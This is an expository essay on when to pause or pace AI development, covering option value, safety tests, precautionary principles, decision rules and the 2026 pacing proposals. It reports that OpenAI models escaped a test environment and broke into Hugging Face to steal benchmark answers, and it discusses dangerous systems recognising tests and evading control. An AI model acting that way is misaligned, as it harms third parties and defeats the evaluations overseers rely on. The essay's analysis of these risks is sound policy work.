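The timing models so far mostly treat a delay as a chance to make a launch safer. A delay can also help people find out which option is better, which is useful even if nothing becomes safer in the meantime. This benefit is called option value, the extra value of being able to decide later with better information.

Economists first analyzed the value of waiting to learn in decisions about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, while preserving it leaves people free to build later. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

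Suppose developing a valley is worth 10, and preserving it is worth either 18 or nothing, with equal odds. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so someone who has to decide today should develop. Someone who can wait and find out would preserve the valley if preservation turns out to be worth 18 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 14 on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 4. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent.

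Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can postpone building a factory should require more than a positive expected profit to build now, because once it builds, it can no longer wait to learn more.

Waiting has option value only under three conditions:

- the act is hard to reverse;
- waiting brings information that bears on the choice;
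- people can still change course when the information arrives.

There is little to gain from waiting if an act is easy to reverse, because people could try it and switch, or if no new information will come, because they would face the same gamble later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The ability to change course needs separate attention because it is the condition most in doubt with AI.

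### The value of waiting for a test

In the example of orders A and B, exactly one order ends well, nobody knows which, and success is worth 100. Choosing now is worth 50. Suppose people could instead wait for a test that picks the right order 80 percent of the time, and that the delay lowers the value of success to 90. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 90 = 72

A less accurate test would justify the same delay, as long as it is right more than about 56 percent of the time.

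A good reason to wait once may not justify waiting again. A second test of the same quality would not be worth another delay that loses a further tenth. If it agreed with the first, people would keep their choice, and if it disagreed, they would be back at even odds. Even if they could then run a third test to break the tie, waiting again would be worth only about 70.5.

There are two ways to measure what the test adds, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how they are related. Without a test, people who waited would still have to guess, which would be worth 45. The test raises this to 72, so the information is worth 27. This is Arrow and Fisher's measure, which economists call quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck instead compare the 72 from waiting for the test with the 50 from the best choice available today, and get 22.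 The difference of 5 between the two measures is the value lost by waiting without learning anything. The figure of 27 leaves out this loss, so it overstates the net gain from waiting.

All of this assumes that people act on the result. Let e be the probability that they can. If they can't, suppose that competition or politics settles the order, and is as likely to settle on the wrong one as the right one. Waiting is then worth

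90[0.8e + 0.5(1 − e)] = 45 + 27e

which is better than choosing now only if e is above about 0.19. That threshold is low because the test is good and the delay is cheap. If the test were right only 60 percent of the time, e would have to be above 0.56. If the delay cost 30 instead of 10, e would have to be above 0.71.

The formula is the same if one order is the default. Suppose order A will go ahead unless people act on a finding that favours B. A finding that favours A then requires no action and changes nothing, so the test is valuable only when it leads people to change their plans. That means a company has to give up a product or a government has to overrule an industry. An estimate of e should therefore be an estimate of how people respond to unwelcome findings.

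There is a little evidence on when it pays to wait and learn. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that AGI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but these are opinions about what labs should do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

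Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model involved. The company's safety policy includes a pledge to pause development if a model reaches the highest tier of danger. Several outside experts thought the incident might qualify, but OpenAI had not confirmed that it did. OpenAI did respond to an alarming finding, but Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in and reported it to the police, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a worrying result that only its own staff knew about.

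### Learning by trying

People can sometimes learn more from a small trial than from waiting. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI fully, wait, or run a pilot. If AI's future progress becomes less predictable but is no faster or slower on average, waiting and piloting become more valuable but full adoption doesn't, because a firm that hasn't committed can still adopt if AI turns out well and drop the idea if it doesn't. The pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

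In Tewari's model, a firm that abandons its pilot loses only what the pilot cost. A trial of dangerous AI may do further harm, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Suppose a test of orders A and B has a chance c of causing a catastrophe. Waiting for the test is then worth 72(1 − c), which is more than 50 as long as c is below about 31 percent. The threshold is this high only because choosing now fails half the time. If one order were already 95 percent certain to succeed, even a perfect test that caused no delay would not be worth a 5 percent risk of catastrophe.

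### When delay is irreversible

Delay can also remove options. People who die during a delay cannot benefit from what comes after it, which is why many of the delays in Bostrom's analysis are short. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when people buy equipment that has only one use.

A pause might also never end. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes two ways this could happen. First, people care much more about immediate downsides than distant ones, so they may postpone the launch each time its date arrives, like someone who resolves to go swimming and then balks at the cold water. Second, the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. By the time those decades have passed, others with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most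 cases. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

Whether this possibility should change the decision depends on how bad a permanent pause would be. Let d be the chance that waiting for the test leads to a permanent pause, and suppose life without either technology is worth 40. Waiting is then worth 72(1 − d) + 40d, which is more than 50 if d is below about 69 percent. For someone who thinks a permanent pause is as bad as extinction, and so worth 0, d must be below about 31 percent.

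Pausing too early can also make later pauses harder. Bostrom warns that people may decide the early pause was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. In the example, this lowers e for the next decision.

### When the prospect of learning favours going ahead

The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting to learn more can justify doing either more or less in the meantime. Which it justifies depends on how today's choice affects what people can do with the information.

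Suppose that building an AI system loses 10 units of value, and that launching it gains 50 if it is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, with equal odds. If nobody can find out whether it is safe before the launch, building and launching it loses 35 on average, so building it isn't worthwhile. If people can find out once they have built it, they will launch it only if it is safe. Building it then gains 15 on average, so the chance to learn makes it worthwhile.

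Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", follows similar reasoning. He recommends moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible, then pausing before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the real system. In the example, though, an unlaunched system does no harm. If it could escape or someone could steal it, building it would already be dangerous.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied dangers that build up with consumption, as pollution does. People choose how much to consume now, while scientists are still learning how harmful it is. Because they will know more later, they will be able to respond better to whatever damage has built up, so they need less protection now. But they will also be able to make better use of a clean environment if it turns out to matter, which is a reason to consume less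 now.

Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly a future risk makes them save. With the kind of utility function in Jones's model of growth and extinction, the condition holds only if the curvature γ is below 1. Jones's examples used values of 1, 2 and 3. At 1 the prospect of learning makes no difference, and at 2 or 3 it justifies fewer precautions now.

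This result fits the gradual spread of AI models better than a single, irreversible launch. If the launch is all-or-nothing, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning still applies, and the prospect of learning favours waiting. The distinction also affects how far option value can support the precautionary principle. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, conclude that economic theory supports the principle only under certain conditions.

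### Bostrom's model of safety tests

Bostrom's model of learning starts when people can first build AGI but don't know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first because researchers now have the real system to study. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

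Researchers run a new test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system's chance of failing the test equals its risk, so a system with a 30 percent risk has a 30 percent chance of failing. After each result, people revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep waiting.

If there was no safety work before AGI became possible, the average risk is 40 percent at the time of the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The best next step depends on the result, so the model gives a rule for responding to test results instead of a launch date. In one scenario, the average wait before launch is 1.4 years for systems that start with a risk of 1 percent, 4.9 years for those that start at 50 percent, and 8.9 years for those that start at 99 percent. People would launch the 1 percent systems at once if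 they knew the true risk, but nobody ever observes it.

Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for people who know equally little at the start but run no tests. The table gives averages for his eight scenarios. The rate of progress in the table applies before AGI and in the five middle years afterwards.

| Safety work before AGI | Rate of progress | Wait without tests | Wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
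|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| None | 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 years | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 years | 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 years | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 10 years | 10% a year | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
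| 20 years | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 10% a year | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Tests lengthen the average wait in four scenarios and shorten it in the other four. In the second row, people without tests should wait 6.3 years, until the five years of fairly good progress are over. Tests let them launch earlier when the results are good, which cuts the average wait by about two years. In the third row, people without tests should launch after 1.3 years, and testing mainly delays the launch of systems that keep failing.

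In the second row, tests also raise the average risk at launch, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom still counts the result as an improvement because people alive today get the benefits of successful launches sooner, though someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would disagree.

Testing raises expected utility by only 0.06 to 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes this partly to how rare and insensitive the tests are. On the schedule in the first row, the first three tests would come about ten weeks, seven months and 20 months after AGI becomes possible, but the fourth not until year six. He adds that the model leaves out a possible benefit of real tests, which is that they might also show researchers what to fix.

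The model is also optimistic in assuming that dangerous systems don't recognise tests. If recognising tests halved a dangerous system's chance of failing them, passing the first test would lower the estimate only from 40 to 34 percent. As Bostrom says, tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results affect the launch.

### Does survival keep humanity's options open?

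Some people use option value to argue for preventing extinction even if nobody knows whether humanity's future will be good. Nobody can reverse extinction, but if humanity survives, people can learn more and change their plans. They might decide, for instance, not to settle space if doing so would spread suffering.

Critics reply that the worst futures are the ones in which people are least able to change course. If a dictator or an indifferent AI controls the future, perhaps nobody could reflect on whether it is going well, let alone stop it. People who could calmly decide to give up a bad project would probably have avoided most of the worst outcomes already. Distance might make changing course even harder, since settlements around different stars could hardly coordinate.

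Suppose, for illustration, that survival has a 60 percent chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of leading to a terrible one worth −200. If people could never change course, survival would be worth −20 on average. If they could always stop a terrible future and bring its value to 0, survival would be worth 60. Survival would have positive value on average if they succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

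Now suppose people could change course 95 percent of the time in the good future but only 5 percent of the time in the terrible one. Their overall chance of being able to change course is 59 percent, far more than a quarter. But they need to change course only in the terrible future, where their chance is 5 percent, so survival is worth −16, hardly better than if they could never change course.

This greatly weakens the argument, although some option value remains. Even decent futures may contain suffering that people could learn to prevent, and later discoveries might change what they think is worth preventing. The critics want people to work harder on making the future better if humanity survives, and to rely less on later generations to correct everything. They don't recommend making extinction more likely. People who expect the future to be good on balance, or who object to extinction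 for the sake of those who would die, don't need the argument to oppose extinction.

Plans to stop AI later have the same weakness. AI development is easiest to halt while systems are still harmless and governments work well. Halting it would be much harder if a system were already evading control or rival countries were racing each other. People who rely on a later halt should estimate e for those harder conditions.

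### Radical optionality

People can raise e by preparing early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. If they start only once the danger is unmistakable, they will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

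Winter and Bullock's proposals include reports from AI companies to the government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more government testing of models. They also want rules that are easy to update, and would let an agency change which models the rules cover without a new law. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system.

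Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost companies little. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock make the radical proposal that governments be willing to spend almost any amount of money, work or political support. They argue that a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify a measure a thousand times over, even with a 95 percent chance that it is wasted.

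That argument is a good case for spending much more, but it doesn't help much in choosing what to fund. It would also justify the $100 million programme for brain emulation, which has an estimated benefit of three in a million. For eight billion people, that is 24,000 lives, at about $4,200 each. Almost any measure would pass this test, so governments still have to compare measures with one another. They are also likely to run short of experts and political support before money.

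Another difficulty with waiting is that, by the formula, raising e from 0 to 0.15 adds nothing to its value, because people should still choose now. An agency that can detect a danger but has no power to respond might be in that position. Once e is above 0.19, each further 10 percentage points add 2.7 to the value of waiting.

Winter and Bullock also argue against early regulation because rules are hard to undo and governments have been bad at predicting technology. This option-value argument can also be made for delaying AI development, since development may be harder to undo than a law. They support going ahead partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which they admit is a rough heuristic. They also point out that AI research would continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restricted it, but that is a separate problem because it involves rivals'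 choices too.

It is hard to predict whether anyone would use the new powers. Information and expertise make a government more able to act, but not more willing. Of the proposals, the conditional rule would help most, because it takes effect when a specified event occurs unless officials decide to stop it.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an option of this kind in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

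The signatories of the open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose statement appears with others in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. This is a good argument for preparing even if one is optimistic about AI. Mowshowitz makes the same case and adds that there will be no time to build the tools for a slowdown once people need them.

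Preparing for a slowdown is easier to agree on than slowing down. One signatory of the letter thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while another opposes stopping AI and promises to fight any attempt to pause it forever. Both can want the option to slow down while disagreeing about when to use it, and the letter sets no conditions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the letter is too mild. He says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that better security and oversight would restrain machines that improve themselves.

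thezvi replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and allowed people with different views to sign. That is probably right, and the support of so many senior researchers is valuable in itself. But the wording that won their support also postponed the hardest part of the agreement.

The option may already exist in a crude form. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require American companies to pace development today with almost no preparation. It could, for example, order them to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective. If this is right, the tools the letter asks for would mainly improve an option the government already has, at least within the United States.

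The government has also shown that it will intervene. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities. These decisions concerned access to finished models, and the government made them with few rules and little transparency. They are evidence that the government can act quickly, but not that it would act on the right findings.

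Some politicians already want companies to use the option. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the leading companies to coordinate their pacing, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The Institute for Progress recommendations

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, tried to turn the employees' request into a plan. It proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power from that research to safety work, defences or useful applications. Under this plan, capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

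IFP's 23 recommendations are preparatory. IFP looked for measures that target serious and irreversible harms, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and would be worth having even if the risks turned out to be small. Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics easily meet the last condition. They also don't depend on anyone deciding to slow AI, so they would still be useful if e were zero.

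The main cost is modest. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions. Other drawbacks are harder to measure. IFP recommends stricter chip export controls to extend the American lead, as well as talks with China on managing the risks together. The controls might give the United States more time and bargaining power, or they might make China less willing to cooperate. IFP also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, since whoever controls the pace of AI could also use that power to punish a company or protect a favoured one.

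The thresholds will largely determine whether anyone uses this option. IFP leaves their exact levels to later analysis, which is reasonable when so little is known about automated research. It reports, for example, that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. But if capabilities are growing exponentially, as IFP notes, policymakers may not have long to decide. Agreeing on a threshold in advance would make a bad result harder to explain away. If companies and governments start negotiating a threshold only after someone may have crossed it, the companies with the most to lose will have a strong incentive to dispute the evidence.

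Governments would also need to know whether others were keeping to an agreement. IFP therefore proposes test sites for verification technology, prizes for better methods, and a data centre whose use inspectors could fully verify. Building one would let governments test inspectors' ability to catch cheating before an international agreement depends on it.

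## Precautionary principles and rules that need no exact probabilities

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, and so does deciding whether to wait for a test. Governments have long had to regulate chemicals, fisheries and food without reliable probabilities. Many appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The rules differ enough that someone can consistently accept one and reject another.

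### Three versions of the principle

The mildest well-known version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government that followed the same rule for AI could not refuse to pay for safety tests merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. But the rule doesn't help anyone choose between orders A and B, because neither order's dangers are certain and the obvious measure against the dangers of one is to choose the other.

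The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment. Bullock (2026), who opposes this approach to AI, describes it as heavy-handed regulation that restricts frontier models until developers can adequately prove their safety. Toby Ord reasons similarly when he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a moratorium continues until society finds a compelling case for lifting it, whereas a pause ends by itself.

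The Wingspread rule blocks both A and B, since nobody can prove that either is safe. That is a clear answer only if people can safely do without both technologies.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a version that is stricter but applies to fewer cases. They reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. For local harm, even serious harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They think this analysis is enough for small amounts of nuclear power, because the risks are local and well studied. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because modified genes can spread everywhere.

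One argument for never risking ruin is that small risks add up when repeated. If it is reasonable to take a risk of one in 10,000 once, it seems just as reasonable to take it again. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 percent. The total stays limited if the risks shrink fast enough. So the argument works well against a habit of taking risks, but less well against a single risk that would make later ones unnecessary, as some people hope building superintelligence would.

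The other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. But this makes a 1 percent risk of ruin as bad as a 50 percent risk. If A carried the first risk and B the second, everyone should prefer A, yet the argument gives no reason to. Winter and Bullock add that the benefits of AI may be as "infinite" as the risks, since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

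### Sunstein's objection

In the early 2000s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, which is that when every option carries some risk, strong versions forbid all of them, including regulation and doing nothing. For example, a rule that requires proof of safety forbids building a nuclear reactor, but it also forbids rejecting the reactor if a coal plant will run in its place. Winter and Bullock also use nuclear power to explain why people distrust early regulation. They write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy would have prevented.

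Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay more attention to new dangers than to familiar ones, and more to losses than to missed gains. They also tend to think of nature as benign.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. Crossing the road can kill the person crossing but not everyone else, so their principle doesn't restrict it or most other everyday activities. They also treat natural risks to the whole planet as practically zero, because life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. They therefore consider leaving things as they are a safe option.

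That may be good enough for crops, but it is less convincing for AI, because today's world no longer has a three-billion-year record. Nuclear weapons are about 80 years old, and current AI models are much newer. People who gave up both technologies in the example would still face these dangers.

Taleb and colleagues warn people who are already in danger against adding something new as protection, because it may bring dangers of its own. They think it is usually better to remove the cause of the threat or to put up barriers that keep failures local. Applied to AI, this advice would mean withdrawing dangerous models, keeping systems separate from one another, and not building a superintelligence for protection. Taleb and colleagues compare growing genetically modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is fair if there is a safer way out,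 as they think there is with famine. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition assumes there is no safer way out.

### Gardiner's and Steel's repairs

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to limit the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life it would be absurd, since almost anything people do could kill them. Gardiner took three conditions for using it from John Rawls and added the last one below:

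- people have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to disregard them;
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept;
- the threats are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

Maximin doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because both can end in extinction and so neither guarantees an acceptable outcome. A third path, M, is the safe but poorer future without either technology. The case for M depends mostly on how much people care about what they would give up. Someone content with life roughly as it is can accept M, but someone who hopes to live for 1,400 years, or who regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, can't.

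The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportional, which involves consistency and efficiency. A version of the principle is consistent if it does not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet this condition. Anyone who uses the principle has to state how much evidence triggers it and how bad the harm must be, and then apply the same standard to the precaution.

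A standard that forbids any act that could plausibly lead to extinction rules out A, but it also rules out switching to B, so B can't be the precaution. A less sensitive standard might forbid only acts with more than a 50 percent risk, in which case people can consistently switch from A to B if A carries a 60 percent risk and B a 40 percent risk. But if nobody has any evidence about which order is safer, every threshold either forbids both or allows both. Steel's version can recommend M as long as M carries no comparable danger. Even then, efficiency would favour a temporary delay over M if the delay gave the same protection with smaller downsides.

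The European Union's version of the precautionary principle avoids Sunstein's problem more simply. According to Winter and Bullock, it requires a cost-benefit analysis that includes the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes it. They think this version may be compatible with their own approach. But comparing costs and benefits brings back the need for probabilities.

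### The rules on the running example

Let M be worth 40 whichever order is right. As before, exactly one of A and B ends well, success is worth 100, and failure is worth 0. The table also gives each path's largest regret, meaning the most it can fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Minimax regret means choosing the path whose largest regret is smallest.

| Path | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Expected value at even odds | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
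|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| M | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Expected value favours A or B, while maximin and minimax regret favour M. This disagreement holds whatever the probability that A is right, because the more promising order always has an expected value of at least 50, which is more than M is worth. Maximin and minimax regret would favour M even if it were worth only 1, because its worst outcome would be 1 rather than 0 and its largest regret would be 99 rather than 100. This is why Gardiner needs the condition about gains.

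People who can give a range of probabilities can use a less extreme rule. They can work out each path's expected value at the least favourable probability in the range, then choose the path with the highest worst-case expected value.

| Probability that A is right | A at its worst | B at its worst | M | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 40 | M |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 45 | 45 | 40 | A or B |
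| 0.35 to 0.5 | 35 | 50 | 40 | B |

M is best only if the range extends both below 0.4 and above 0.6. So, unlike under maximin, even modest evidence about the two orders can change the decision.

However, people could also toss a coin between A and B. The coin has an even chance of picking the right order, whichever that is, so the toss has an expected value of 50 at every probability in the range. Tossing the coin is better than M by worst-case expectation and by average regret (50 against 60). Only maximin still favours M, because the coin may pick the wrong order.

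People gain from the coin toss only if they commit to obeying it. Once the coin has landed on A, they are as uncertain about A as they were before, and with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 they would rather switch to M. Most people would hate to settle humanity's future with a coin toss, but the range of probabilities doesn't explain their reluctance. They may prefer a certain 40 to a gamble worth 50, and they should then defend that preference as a view about risk.

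### Regret

Under minimax regret, removing an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose B turns out to be technically impossible, while A remains as dangerous as before. If A ends badly, the best choice in hindsight is now M, so the regret from choosing A is only 40. The regret from choosing M when A would have succeeded is still 60. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from M to A.

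Ord objects to letting regret guide decisions at all. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says no textbook on rationality tells people to decide by whether they might feel like a "chump". His example is writing another book, which would take about five years from the idea to have enough impact to justify the effort. He would feel terrible if transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 percent, and he thinks longer projects often achieve ten times as much as short ones. If a short project is worth 1, the long one has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8.

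The textbook rule of minimax regret would support Ord here, because it picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Choosing the long project leads to a regret of 1 if AI comes early, while choosing the short one leads to a regret of 9 if AI comes late. People who are afraid of feeling foolish count the regret of trying and failing but forget the regret of never having tried. They can make this mistake about the pace of AI in either direction, by fearing only a needless pause or only a failure to pause.

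Ord's tenfold advantage is itself an estimate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that work aimed at an early arrival of AI has more leverage, partly because fewer people do it and an early arrival is more dangerous. Ord agreed with most of this, but did not think everyone should therefore concentrate on short projects.

### Bostrom's rule

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people should maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. People using the rule have to compare probabilities, but they don't have to put a value on every outcome.

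Bostrom later explained why he does not use maximin instead. No option removes the risk of extinction completely, so extinction is the worst outcome of every option. People following maximin would therefore act as if the end were near and enjoy themselves. The same problem weakens the case for M, which guarantees 40 only because the example stipulates it. A real version of M would carry some risk of extinction, so its worst outcome would be no better than that of A or B.

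In the example, Maxipok's recommendation depends on whether a safe but poorer future counts as acceptable or as an existential catastrophe. If it is acceptable, M is best, because M is certain to avoid catastrophe and orders A and B each avoid it only half the time. Under Bostrom's own definition, permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe, so M is certain to fail and people should choose A or B. Maxipok ranks these two equally until people have some reason to think one is safer. They should then choose that order, even if they don't know how much safer it is.

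Maxipok treats all acceptable outcomes alike, so it is a good substitute for expected value only if those outcomes are nearly equal in value. Suppose M counts as acceptable and order A has a 99 percent chance of success. Maxipok still favours M, which gives up 59 points of expected value for one percentage point of safety. Bostrom's argument can justify such a trade if the only loss is a delay, but not if the future is permanently poorer. In 2003 he estimated that, for a utilitarian who counts all future people, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

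### Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit

The people who set the rules seldom build the technology. Companies decide how fast to develop it, and they usually know more about it than regulators do. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model this problem in *Technology Speed Limits*.

In each period of the model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back later. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the effect grows with scale. People learn whether it is good or bad by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Sometimes they need both, as when a side effect appears only at a large scale and after some years.

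The company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. Suppose society gains 10 from scaling up if the technology is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and the company gets the whole gain but bears only half the loss. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above 50 percent, but the company will want to go ahead if that chance is above 33 percent.

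The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned in private, or exactly how willing it is to take risks. But it has a starting probability that the technology is good, and it knows how its own evidence will develop. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator work out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information, then make this path a ceiling. The company may go slower without penalty but may not go faster, and the ceiling moves as the regulator learns more.

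Under this policy, society does at least as well on average as it would with the regulator in control, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. No other combination of taxes and limits can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then nobody can improve on the regulator's best path.

The ceiling achieves this because the company is more willing to gamble than society is. If the company goes as fast as the ceiling allows, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen. If it goes slower, it has seen discouraging evidence or expects to learn something by waiting, and any reason strong enough to hold the company back is strong enough for society too. In the numerical example, if nothing more can be learned, a company that holds back must think the chance that the technology is good is no higher than 33 percent. Society would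 want it to hold back at any chance below 50 percent.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, considers the case where people learn only by doing. It recommends an upfront fee for risky research and a hard quota on experiments. When people also learn by waiting, several policies can still offer the best guarantee at the outset, but the adaptive limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy with the best guarantee has this property, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

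Suppose a policy pays the company more the closer it gets to the ceiling. Partway through, the regulator would do better to cancel the payments, because the company would then stop sooner when it saw bad signs. If the company expects the regulator to change the rules, it may speed up or slow down to influence the new ones. The adaptive limit avoids this because it always matches what the regulator would choose given the current evidence.

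The result also holds if people can make a bad technology safe over time, as long as larger scale doesn't make this easier. However, the guarantee covers only the regulator's ignorance about the company. To set the ceiling, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is good. A regulator that could only put this probability between 0.3 and 0.7 would first have to adopt another rule, such as worst-case expectation. The model doesn't help to choose between A and B either, because it has a single technology that people can safely leave alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

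Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. The second point is a good one, but the first is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dangerous choice can turn out well several times in a row.

### Resilience instead of prediction

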